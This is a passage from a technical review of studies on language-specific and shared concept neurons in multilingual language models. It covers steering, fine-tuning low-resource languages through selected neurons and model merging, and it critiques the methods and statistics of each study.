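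Part of the overlap could come from names and numbers in the test sentences, which translations often keep. A neuron that responds to "Richter" would look like an earthquake neuron in several languages. But matching strings should produce overlap mainly in the early layers and from the start of training. In BLOOM-560M, the first layer had the most concept neurons at step 1,000, but few of them were the same across languages. The strong overlap developed later in training, in layers 10 to 17.

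The finer checkpoints of the 257-million-parameter model also show the order in which languages align. A division between Cyrillic-script and Latin-script languages appeared first. By step 512, it had grown stronger, and languages within the same family had begun to align. Germanic and Romance languages aligned more with each other than with the African languages in the set, such as Zulu and Swahili, although all of these languages use the Latin script.

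In the fully trained BLOOM-560M, Latin-script languages still differed clearly from the rest. But Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related and each have their own script, aligned closely. Script seems to affect concept neurons early in training and still have some influence at the end, but it doesn't prevent related languages from sharing them. These measurements cover concept neurons, so they can't show whether language-specific neurons develop in the same order.

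### Spanish neurons that produce English text

Riemenschneider and Frank next tested how the concept neurons affect what BLOOM-560M writes. They took the top 500 neurons for a sense in Spanish, fixed each one at its median activation on Spanish sentences with that sense, and had the model write 100 texts from an empty prompt. They repeated this for all 200 senses and at several checkpoints.

At step 1,000, the model wrote mostly punctuation. By step 10,000, the earthquake neurons led to text about an earthquake, and the output across all senses was mainly in Spanish, with some English, Portuguese and Chinese. At step 400,000, most of the output was in English, including a sample from the earthquake neurons that begins "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday." Neurons selected from Chinese text showed the same trend, but those selected from Swahili text never produced a notable amount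 of Swahili.

The selection compares Spanish sentences with other Spanish sentences, so it doesn't favour neurons for Spanish in general. The Spanish output at step 10,000 probably came from the concept neurons, which may have promoted words such as *terremoto* ("earthquake"). By step 400,000, these neurons no longer determined the language, and the model fell back on the languages it had seen most. English in this experiment therefore looks like a default rather than the language in which the model stores the concept.

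Kojima and colleagues had held neurons selected for a language at fixed values in a somewhat larger BLOOM model, and 93% of the texts it generated were in that language. Together, the two experiments suggest that trained BLOOM models use largely different neurons to determine a text's content and its language, a separation that language routing requires.

However, Riemenschneider and Frank measured only the language of the texts. Their evidence that the output stays on the concept is a few printed examples of varying quality. One, from the Chinese earthquake neurons, mentions risks to a city and its infrastructure but no earthquake. Unsteered texts from each checkpoint would also help, because a model that had become more likely to start in English would write more English regardless of what the fixed neurons did.

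The cause of the merging is also uncertain. If limited capacity forces languages to share neurons, they should share more of them in a smaller model trained on the same text. Riemenschneider and Frank found similar trends in both BLOOM models but did not test whether languages share more neurons in the smaller one because of its size.

### Shared neurons in newer models

*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar change across 20 released models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers selected neurons for each language by how much removing them changes their layer's output, the method some of them had used in the Vicuna experiments.

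They did this for English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. The shared set $S$ contains the neurons that count for all six languages. The exclusive set $E_\ell$ contains all the other neurons that count for language $\ell$. They then compared the sizes of the two:

$$\text{shared ratio} = \frac{|S|}{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{\ell} |E_\ell|}$$

"Exclusive" is a loose name for the second set. A neuron that matters for every language except Swahili is in the exclusive sets of the other five. If this neuron also matters for Swahili in a newer model, the ratio goes up, although the neuron was never specific to one language.

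Shared and exclusive neurons each made up about 0.3% of a model's neurons. Within a series, the ratio rose from one generation to the next, as did scores on multilingual knowledge and mathematics tests, and Chen and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.92 between the two. But a group such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 has only three members, and three random values would fall in the predicted order one time in six.

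They also compared how much each set matters. For each language, they removed the shared and the exclusive neurons separately and divided the rise in perplexity by the number of neurons removed:

$$\mathrm{Imp}_\ell = \frac{\Delta\mathrm{PPL}_{S,\ell}\,/\,|S|}{\Delta\mathrm{PPL}_{E,\ell}\,/\,|E_\ell|}$$

A value of 1 means that shared and exclusive neurons matter equally. A model's summary score is the logarithm of 1 plus the average value across languages. In Qwen1.5 and the first Llama, the two kinds of neuron had similar effects. In Qwen2.5, removing shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing exclusive ones, while removing the same number of random neurons hardly changed perplexity. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models have developed a small, language-independent core for abstract thought.

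Perplexity exaggerates such differences because it grows exponentially with the loss. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and removing the exclusive neurons raises its loss by 1, while removing an equal number of shared neurons raises it by 8. Perplexity then rises by about 17 in the first case and 29,800 in the second. The second rise is over 1,700 times the first, although the loss rose only eight times as much.

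A neuron can matter in every language yet have nothing to do with meaning. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the most active neurons for this reason. Chen and colleagues' definition does not exclude them, so such neurons could account for much of the damage. Running the same procedure on six kinds of English text would show how much of the effect comes from differences between languages.

Successive releases also differ in data, tokenizer and length of training, so they are not stages in the training of one model. Model size also affects the score. Chen and colleagues' example of a low score is Llama 3.2 1B, which is newer but smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, their example of a high score. Their result agrees in direction with Riemenschneider and Frank's, but importance for a language and alignment of concepts are different measures, and only Riemenschneider and Frank observed the change within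 a single training run.

### Continued pretraining on Basque

Sarasua and Saralegi (2025), in *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?* ("Language-specific neurons in LLMs?"), compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama-eus-8B, a version of the same model with continued pretraining on Basque text. They ran LAPE on both models in Basque, French, Spanish and English, using a million Wikipedia tokens per language. All four languages use the Latin alphabet, so script can't explain the differences between them.

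Basque had the most language-specific neurons in both models, and English had by far the fewest. After the extra training, Basque had about 17% fewer than before, and the other three languages had more. The neurons' distribution across layers stayed much the same.

Deactivating the Basque neurons raised perplexity most in Basque in the original model, but not in the adapted one. Deactivating the English neurons had no specific effect on English in either model. Sarasua and Saralegi suggest that once a model specializes in a language, its knowledge of that language spreads over very many neurons and the language-specific neurons lose their function, though they say this still needs testing.

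The counts alone are weak support for this idea, because LAPE selects at most 1% of the neurons, about 4,600 in each model. If some Basque neurons become less specific and drop out, French or Spanish neurons that had narrowly missed the cutoff can be selected in their place even though they haven't changed. One could avoid this by applying the original model's entropy cutoff to both models.

The deactivation result is harder to explain this way, but perplexity may account for some of it. The original model presumably predicts Basque badly, so its perplexity is high, and the same rise in loss adds more to a high perplexity than to a low one. For example, a rise of 0.2 adds about 8.9 to a perplexity of 40 but only 1.8 to a perplexity of 8. If Sarasua and Saralegi measured absolute changes in perplexity, the Basque neurons would appear to lose importance as the model improved, even if removing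 them raised the loss by the same amount.

The adapted model may also signal Basque partly through neurons that are active on everything except Basque, which LAPE does not detect. DLN found this pattern for English in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Aligning answers across languages

*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (Shimao Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) studies training that makes a model's answers in other languages more like its English ones. For example, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem in Chinese. A translation model estimates how likely each answer is as a translation of the English one, and the model is then trained to favor the answers with higher estimates.

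They counted neurons before and after this training in two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models, using ten languages and their own variant of LAPE. They assign a neuron to each language in which its activation probability is above a threshold. A neuron is language-specific if it is assigned to one language, language-related if it is assigned to two to nine, and general if it is assigned to all ten. When they trained on several languages, the number of language-specific neurons fell, and the numbers of language-related and general neurons rose.

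Training on Chinese and German alone raised average accuracy in one of the models from 57.8% to 63.6%. Much of the improvement was in other languages, such as Russian (from 59.2% to 71.2%) and French (from 56.8% to 69.2%). The neuron counts also changed by almost the same amount in trained and untrained languages:

| Average per language | Language-specific neurons | Language-related neurons |
|---|---|---|
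| Before training, languages other than English | 613 | 2,006 |
| Change in Chinese and German | −37 | +232 |
| Change in the other languages | −36 | +205 |

Many of the new related neurons were probably unselected before the training, or already counted for several languages and gained another. Language-specific neurons turning into shared ones would not easily explain the whole increase. If a French neuron starts to count for Spanish too, French loses a specific neuron, and both languages gain a related one. With an average loss of 37 specific neurons per language, such conversions would add only about 74 related neurons per language. An increase of 200 or more would require each converted neuron to count for about six languages.

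Alignment changed the set of language-specific neurons less than switching the test material did. About 96% of these neurons stayed the same after alignment, but only 81% did when Shimao Zhang and colleagues used a different set of mathematics problems. For language-related neurons, the overlap was about 92% in both comparisons.

They suggest that the newly shared neurons help the untrained languages. Deactivating only those neurons would test this. If accuracy in Russian and French then fell towards its original level, the neurons would be part of the reason for the improvement.

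### Fine-tuning on translation

Translation training had the opposite effect on neuron counts. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each to translate in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They applied a version of LAPE separately to the source tokens and the translation tokens. The table gives the number of neurons for each Indian language before and after fine-tuning.

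| Language | Source text, before | Source text, after | Translation, before | Translation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 542 | 1,004 | 697 | 743 |
| Bengali | 701 | 827 | 665 | 780 |
| Tamil | 950 | 2,562 | 557 | 1,370 |
| Telugu | 546 | 1,094 | 574 | 706 |

All the counts rose, and the increase for source text was mostly in the first layer. More training in a language therefore doesn't always reduce the number of neurons specific to it, although the Basque study might suggest that it does. But the two studies used different comparison languages. Each Indian language here also has its own script, so a first-layer neuron that responds to Tamil letters would count as a Tamil neuron.

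Gain and colleagues also report a large rise in the number of neurons LAPE selects for the translations when the models translate into English, for example from 1,680 to 3,472 for Hindi. But these translations are all in English, whatever the Indian source language, so the count can't measure specificity to Hindi. LAPE still selects its fixed share of neurons, as it would for an English corpus split at random.

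The fine-tuned models mostly continued to use the same neurons. Gain and colleagues measured how often each neuron fires and compared these rates layer by layer using cosine similarity. Between fine-tuned models, the similarity was typically above 0.98 in the middle and upper layers. However, this measure can miss changes in a small group of neurons. If firing rates averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the most specific 1% of neurons dropped from 0.8 to 0.05 while the others stayed the same, the similarity would still be about 0.99.

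They found a much clearer difference when they merged models by combining the weight changes from fine-tuning. The table gives average BLEU scores over the four languages.

| Direction | Original model | Separate fine-tuned models | Best merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian languages to English | 10.8 | 32.6 | 22.1 |
| English to Indian languages | 2.3 | 18.2 | 3.6 |

Merging preserved much of the improvement when all the models translated into English, but almost none when each translated into a different language. Gain and colleagues attribute this to the last layers, where the models' internal vectors for the translations had become very different. They also report that restoring the upper layers of the model for the target language improved the translations.

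The scores of the separate models suggest a simpler explanation for the same failure. On Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, the model fine-tuned to write Hindi scored below 1 on chrF, while the original model scored between 16 and 24. chrF measures, from 0 to 100, how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference. A score below 1 means almost no characters in common, as expected if the model kept writing Hindi. Fine-tuning had probably restricted each model to one output language, so merging combined changes that favoured four different languages. If so, the changes conflicted over which language to write, and the models could still share much of their processing of the input.

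### How the training data are grouped

Armstrong and colleagues argue that models develop separate neurons for different languages, but not for different school subjects, because texts in different languages share fewer tokens than texts on different subjects. On their account, training on Chinese mainly changes parameters useful for Chinese tokens and leaves those used for English largely unchanged. Over billions of tokens, this would produce separate neurons for the two languages.

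As evidence of separation, they report that the neuron sets for English, Spanish, Chinese and code hardly overlap, with a Jaccard similarity below 0.003 for every pair. But their score makes a low overlap likely, because a neuron's shares for the four types of text add up to 1, so it can rarely rank near the top for two of them. The sets for school subjects also overlap by less than 0.02, although removing those neurons does no clearly selective damage. The damage from masking language neurons is better evidence of separation. In Mistral 7B, masking only 0.5% of the neurons for Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by 6.1, about two thirds of the rise that Armstrong and colleagues saw when they masked far more.

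If this explanation is right, the neurons of languages that share many tokens should be harder to separate. The programming-language results are consistent with this, since the neurons LAPE identified for C# and Java had little effect specific to either language. A direct test could train two small models on the same Hindi, Urdu and English text, one in the original scripts and one in Latin letters, and compare how much removing each language's neurons affects the other languages.

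Riemenschneider and Frank found that concept neurons became more alike even across languages with few tokens in common, so different tokens don't keep all neurons separate by language. The grouping of the data therefore explains neurons close to the input and output, where the model has to handle particular tokens, better than it explains those in the middle layers.

Armstrong and colleagues also measured how masking Chinese neurons affects accuracy on English mathematics problems. Compared with masking random neurons, it changed accuracy by +0.7 percentage points in Mistral, −1.3 in Qwen and −10.0 in Llama. They attribute the differences to how much Chinese mathematics each model probably saw in pretraining. But by that explanation Qwen should show the largest drop, because it comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and probably saw the most. The samples were also small.

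Armstrong and colleagues studied three models, all instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests. In all three, the Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, whereas Tang and colleagues also found a peak in the early layers of LLaMA-2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves the early language-specific processing into the shared part of the model.

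However, Sarasua and Saralegi found the same late concentration in Llama 3.1 8B, which had no instruction tuning, with a peak around layer 29 of 32. BLOOM 7.1B had no early peak either. Gain and colleagues found that further fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model added neurons in the first layer. The difference from LLaMA-2 therefore more likely comes from the model family, perhaps its tokenizer, than from instruction tuning. Applying the same score to one model before and after instruction tuning would test this.

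## Whether changing these neurons helps low-resource languages

Steering can make a model write in Maltese more often, but it doesn't improve the model's Maltese. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether researchers can use these neurons to make a model better at understanding and writing languages with little training data. Both used LAPE to select neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. Mondal and colleagues found almost no benefit. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, report gains across 12 languages from training about 1% or less of the parameters.

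### Fixing activations during a task

Mondal and colleagues studied zero-shot transfer, in which a model learns a task from English examples and then does it in another language without having seen examples in that language. They used two tasks, XNLI and XQuAD. In XQuAD, the model answers a question by picking out part of a given passage. During the test, they held the target language's neurons at a fixed value, such as their average activation on Wikipedia text in that language. If the model's ability in the language depends on these neurons, keeping them at a typical level might help.

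The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with LAPE's neurons. The XNLI figures are accuracy, and the XQuAD figures are the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

| Task and language | No change | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
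| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 | 10 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 | 37 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 | 33 |

The largest gain on XNLI, for Urdu, was four more correct answers per thousand. On XQuAD, fixing the Chinese neurons at their mean reduced exact matches from 56% to 10%. F1, which gives credit for partial overlap, fell less, from 77.5 to 62.8, so the answers were better than the exact matches suggest. In Mistral Nemo, the same intervention halved the exact matches in Chinese, from 47% to 24%, and left F1 almost unchanged (74.9 and 74.0). The model still found roughly the right part of the passage, but its answers probably began or ended in the wrong place.

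Setting the neurons chosen by the 90th-percentile criterion to their mean activation gave one larger gain, raising exact matches in Chinese from 56% to 61% in Llama. But in Mistral Nemo, the same method lowered exact matches in Vietnamese from 39% to 11%. For each task, Mondal and colleagues tried eight values on 12 combinations of model, method and language, so a few gains would be likely by chance.

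They attribute the failures to polysemanticity. If a neuron also has another function that the task needs, setting it to a constant value removes that function. This fits Kojima and colleagues' finding that setting a language's neurons to fixed values made translations worse when the prompt already named the language.

Mondal and colleagues also report that setting neurons to zero raises perplexity without a matching fall in task scores, and they argue that zeroing a neuron may not really deactivate it. Their XNLI results support the first point, since zeroing lowered scores by at most 1.6 percentage points in any language. But on XQuAD, zeroing the neurons LAPE identified lowered Mistral Nemo's exact matches from 39% to 13% in Vietnamese and from 47% to 14% in Chinese. Models may be able to do XNLI, like CRANE's multiple-choice tests, without the neurons that help them write in a language.

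Mondal and colleagues seem to have recorded the activation function's inputs. If they then replaced its outputs with low percentiles of these numbers, they set some neurons to values that never occur in normal use.

### Training the neurons on English examples

Mondal and colleagues next trained the neurons with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it. To restrict the change to chosen neurons, they multiplied this product by a mask $M$, which is 1 for those neurons' weights and 0 elsewhere:

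$$W' = W + M \otimes (BA)$$

In one study, researchers trained the English neurons, the target language's neurons or both, always on English XNLI examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, with neurons identified by LAPE, accuracy was 80.1 to 80.2% in Vietnamese, 74.9% in Hindi and 69.8 to 70.0% in Urdu. Training ten random neurons per layer instead gave almost the same accuracy, at 80.1%, 74.8% and 69.8%.

This is weak evidence against training language-specific neurons in general. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers and the classification layer, which, as they point out, could learn the task by themselves. Training on English examples is a bigger problem. Training changes a neuron's output vector in proportion to the neuron's activation, so an Urdu neuron that fires on 60% of Urdu tokens and 5% of English ones would get one twelfth as many substantial updates from English text as from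 the same amount of Urdu text. The examples also contained no Urdu, so the neuron couldn't learn anything new about the language from them.

### Training them on text in the language

Gurgurov and colleagues ran LAPE on 12 languages: Afrikaans, Estonian, Georgian, Icelandic, Latvian, Lithuanian, Macedonian, Maltese, Nepali, Slovak, Slovenian and Welsh. They considered the 5% of neurons with the lowest scores, instead of the usual 1%. They then trained the selected neurons' weights on up to 100 million tokens of web text per language, with no task examples, and froze everything else, including attention.

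A neuron's trainable weights are its gate weights, which compute its gate value, its up weights, which compute its second factor, and its down weights, which are the vector it writes. Each set has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, so a neuron has 12,288 trainable weights. The 1,150 Georgian neurons have 14.1 million weights in total, or 0.18% of the model. The 6,020 Welsh neurons have 74.0 million, or 0.92%.

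Gurgurov and colleagues compared this method with five other ways to train on the same text. The first trained an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The second used LoRA on all the feed-forward blocks, and the third used IA³, which learns only factors that scale some of the model's activations. The fourth trained all the feed-forward weights, and the fifth trained the whole model.

The target-language average in the table combines four BLEU translation scores (two test sets, each in both directions), accuracy on the reading test Belebele, and accuracy on SIB-200, a topic classification test. The general average covers six English tests of knowledge and common sense. All figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the languages.

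| What they trained | Share of parameters | Belebele | SIB-200 | Target-language average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 66.5 | 40.9 | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| Whole model | 100% | 21.2 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| All feed-forward weights | 70% | 38.4 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 38.6 |
| LoRA | 0.7% | 56.6 | 33.4 | 28.4 | 56.1 |
| IA³ | 0.006% | 64.3 | 42.2 | 30.1 | 63.2 |
| Random neurons | 0.2–1% | 59.8 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
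| LAPE's neurons | 0.2–1% | 66.8 | 44.9 | 33.0 | 63.0 |

Fine-tuning only LAPE's neurons gave the best target-language average and barely lowered scores on the general tests. Gurgurov and colleagues describe the collapse after full fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old abilities. But the fully fine-tuned model scored 34.9% on PIQA, a general test with two options, where guessing gives 50%, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Long training on plain web text may have damaged its ability to answer with a letter more than its knowledge. Mixing some English or some questions into the training text might have prevented much of this, so the table probably understates how well full fine-tuning can do.

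In Llama, scores rose by 8.8 points for Maltese, 6.7 for Estonian, and about 2 each for Slovak and Lithuanian, but fell by 1.1 for Georgian. Gurgurov and colleagues found that languages with less text on the web tended to gain more. This may be because the model had already learned much of what the training text could teach it about the other languages. The researchers suggest that Georgian had too few neurons to hold new knowledge.

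They also varied the amount of text from 50 to 200 million tokens in seven languages. Performance improved with more text in five of them but got worse in Lithuanian and Maltese. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned about 0.1% of a model's parameters, using neurons selected by removing them one at a time. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, that study covered four high-resource languages and used 100 to 800 documents, and the benefit levelled off after 400 because the model overfitted to its training source. Eight hundred documents are probably a small fraction of 50 million tokens, so each study is weak evidence about the limits of the other. Zhao and colleagues' neurons were also not necessarily specific to one language.

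### Better learning or less damage

Random neurons are the most useful comparison because the number of trained weights is the same. The table gives averages over the 12 languages for all three models that Gurgurov and colleagues tested, calculated from their results for each language.

| Model | Target language: no training | Random | LAPE | General: no training | Random | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
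| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 63.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 26.2 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 67.8 | 59.6 | 64.5 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 25.7 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |

In models other than Llama, changing random neurons produced most of the improvement in the target language. In Mistral Nemo, this worked better than changing LAPE's neurons in seven of the 12 languages. LAPE's advantage over random neurons is larger on the general tests and appears in every model, but Mistral Nemo still lost more than 3 points even with LAPE's neurons. The claim that the method fully preserves general abilities therefore holds only for Llama.

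Even Llama's results fit this pattern. Averaged over the four translation tests, BLEU rose from 18.3 to 22.1 after training random neurons and to 22.4 after training LAPE's. Nearly all of LAPE's lead comes from Belebele and SIB-200, where training random neurons made the model worse. In both tests, as in the general tests, the model chooses an answer from a list. So, judging by translation, training random neurons taught the model about as much of the language as training LAPE's did, but it disturbed the model's ability to answer this kind of question.

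SIB-200 has only 204 test items per language, so its scores are noisy. Nepali accuracy on the benchmark rose from 36.3% to 57.8%, which accounts for over half of Nepali's average gain of 5.8 points.

Changing LAPE's neurons may do less damage because English text seldom activates them, and changing the vector a neuron writes has little effect on text where the neuron is nearly inactive. The same would be true if the neurons detected Georgian letters or frequent Maltese tokens, so the method's success doesn't favour the control view over the token view. However, English was not among the 12 comparison languages, so LAPE could still select an Afrikaans neuron that also fires on English.

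The layers the neurons are in could matter as much as which neurons are chosen. LAPE's neurons are mostly in the upper layers, while Gurgurov and colleagues drew the random ones evenly from all layers. Perhaps training any small set of upper-layer neurons would leave the model's other abilities intact. Training random neurons drawn from the same layers in the same proportions would test that. A second control would be to train the Slovak neurons on Maltese text. If performance in Maltese improved just as much and performance in English dropped just as little, it would be enough to find neurons that are rarely active on English text.

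Sparse training alone doesn't explain the results, since training random neurons is as sparse as training LAPE's neurons but has different effects. Sparsity probably explains part of the gap between both methods and full fine-tuning. However, Gurgurov and colleagues also used one-tenth the learning rate for full fine-tuning, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

### Which weights change

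After training, the down weights had changed 3 to 5 times as much as the gate and up weights in Llama's later layers. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that adaptation to a language happens mainly in those down weights. On their account, the gate and up weights select features that the model already has, and the down weights determine how those features affect the output. In the last layers, a neuron's output has a fairly direct effect on the scores of particular tokens, so training may mostly be changing these neurons to promote better Maltese or Nepali tokens.

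But the weights that change most aren't necessarily the ones that help most. Gurgurov and colleagues also trained the parts separately in six languages:

| Weights trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9 |
| Up | 34.6 |
| Down | 34.4 |
| Gate and up | 34.6 |
| Up and down | 35.8 |
| All three | 36.2 |

Training only the up weights gave as much improvement as training only the down weights, even though the up weights changed much less. Training both gave about 90% of the full gain, so the gate weights, which control when the neuron fires, seem to matter least. The model can apparently improve at a language without these neurons becoming better at detecting it. Results for individual languages were less consistent, and Macedonian did best with the down weights alone.

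Training also made the model's vectors for translated sentences more alike. Averaged over layers and language pairs, their cosine similarity was 0.905 with LAPE's neurons and 0.877 with random ones. Gurgurov and colleagues take this as a sign of more language-neutral representations. Measuring unrelated sentences would help test this interpretation, because their vectors might also have become more alike.

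### Why the two studies disagree

The fine-tuning experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Mondal and colleagues | Gurgurov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | English task examples | Web text in the target language |
| What they trained | Masked LoRA updates, attention and a classification layer | The selected neurons' own weights |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Languages | Vietnamese, Hindi, Urdu | 12 others, mostly European |
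| Test | XNLI | Translation, reading and topic classification |

Neither study varied these one at a time, but some results bear on individual differences. The method of selecting neurons is unlikely to explain the flat results, because Mondal and colleagues got them with both LAPE and their own criterion. The effect of the form of update is harder to judge. In the second study, LoRA did worse than training LAPE's neurons, but it also changed every neuron in the feed-forward blocks. Gain and colleagues found that LoRA can teach a model to translate into Indian languages about as well as full fine-tuning does, with an average BLEU of 18.0 compared with 18.2 from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. They had trained on millions of translated sentences and chosen the best of eight LoRA settings. Low-rank updates therefore don't in themselves prevent a model from learning these languages,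 though the mask might.

The two studies' results conflict partly because they used different tests. Belebele is the second study's closest test to XNLI, and training LAPE's neurons in Llama raised the Belebele score by only 0.3 points, so the two studies' results for text understanding in Llama nearly agree. Most of Llama's gains were in translation and topic classification, which Mondal and colleagues didn't test.

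Reading can improve a great deal when the model starts from a lower level. Aya Expanse's average on Belebele rose from 60.8 to 74.2 with LAPE's neurons and to 73.3 with random ones. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the model's multilingual design makes it easier to adapt. A simpler explanation is that it had more to learn, because none of the 12 languages is among the 23 it officially supports.

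The training text is probably the main reason for the disagreement. One study tested whether adjusting Urdu neurons helps a model apply in Urdu what it learned in English, while the other trained the model on a large amount of new text in the target language. Four runs could test this explanation by combining each kind of text with each kind of update, using the same neurons and languages throughout. If masked LoRA on Urdu web text improved Urdu XNLI scores, the English training examples would be the likely cause of the earlier failure.

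### Adding parameters where the neurons are

Another approach uses the neurons only as a guide to where a model needs more capacity. In *NeuronMoE*, Li and Yanaka (2026) extended Llama 3.2 3B to Greek, Turkish and Hungarian with a mixture of experts. This design puts several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, in a layer, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. They froze the original model and trained the new experts on 2 billion tokens per language. They then trained the router on a small amount of text that included English, to help the model keep its old abilities.

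To decide how many experts each layer should have, they counted its language-specific neurons using Kojima and colleagues' ranking. If $S_\ell$ is the number of neurons in layer $\ell$ that are specific to English or the new language, the number of experts is

$$E_\ell = E_{min} + \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{S_\ell - S_{min}}{S_{max} - S_{min}}\,(E_{max} - E_{min})\right)$$

For Greek, the number of neurons per layer ranges from 6 to 342, and each layer gets 1 to 6 experts. Layer 21 has 232 neurons, which is 0.67 of the way from 6 to 342, so it gets 1 + 3 = 4 experts. Most middle layers get only one.

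The baseline, LayerMoE, gives more experts to layers where the attention outputs for the two languages differ more. The table shows the average over four multiple-choice tests in the new language after the first stage of training.

| Language | Original model | LayerMoE (84 experts) | NeuronMoE | Experts in NeuronMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 45.4 | 49.4 | 48.1 | 49 |
| Turkish | 44.5 | 47.9 | 46.8 | 50 |
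| Hungarian | 45.7 | 50.1 | 48.0 | 47 |

Li and Yanaka describe NeuronMoE's performance as comparable to LayerMoE's, with about 40% fewer experts. NeuronMoE kept about two thirds of LayerMoE's improvement in Greek and Turkish and half in Hungarian. On Belebele in Hungarian, it scored 60.1, close to the original model's 59.7, while LayerMoE scored 64.2. The expert counts appear to include each layer's original block. If so, NeuronMoE added 21 experts for Greek and LayerMoE added 56, which is a larger saving than 40%.

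These results don't show that neuron counts are a good guide to placing experts, because no baseline places the same number of experts by another rule. The first 20 experts may bring most of the benefit wherever they are placed. Li and Yanaka tested a version based only on English neuron counts, and its Greek average was lower, at 47.3. They take this as evidence that the target language's neurons matter, but that version also had 12 fewer experts. All the results come from single runs.

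The allocation in the first layer is also odd. This layer gets the most experts, but in the original model it has 322 neurons specific to English and only 21 specific to Greek. English can still use the original block, so it is unclear why the English neurons should justify more capacity for Greek. Counting only the Greek neurons would move most of the experts to the later layers, and comparing the two allocations with the same total number of experts would be a fairer test.

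### Combining several languages in one model

When neurons are trained separately for each language, each language has its own weights to store and load. Merging the trained models would avoid this, but Gain and colleagues found that merging worked poorly when the models generated text in different languages. They then repeated the experiment with languages that the original model already handled better. The table gives average BLEU for translation from English.

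| Target languages | Original model | Separate models | Best merged model | One model trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, French, Arabic, Ukrainian | 19.4 | 24.8 | 20.9 | 24.8 |
| Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu | 2.3 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 11.2 |

Merging kept about a quarter of the improvement in the first group and less than a tenth in the second, where the model started out weakest. Training one model on all four languages worked better in both groups. In the first group, it matched the separate models, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the poor merging results there.

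Merging also failed within a single language pair. Gain and colleagues merged a model that translates from English into an Indian language with one that translates the other way. The best method averaged 24.3 BLEU into English, compared with 32.6 for the separate models. The best average into the Indian languages was 4.8, compared with 18.2. Each merged model involved only one Indian language, so competition between Indian languages can't explain the drop. The changes for writing English may conflict with those for writing Hindi.

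Keeping a separate LoRA update for each language and loading the right one avoids the conflict, but it requires knowing which language is needed. Merging the updates gave a BLEU score of less than 0.1.

The sparse updates of Gurgurov and colleagues might combine better, because updates for languages with different neurons change different weights. One could add the Maltese and Welsh updates to the same model without averaging them. Closely related languages such as Slovak and Slovenian share some neurons, so their updates would change some of the same weights. Even updates that share no weights might each push the model towards their own language. Translating into Maltese and Welsh with the combined model would show whether this happens.
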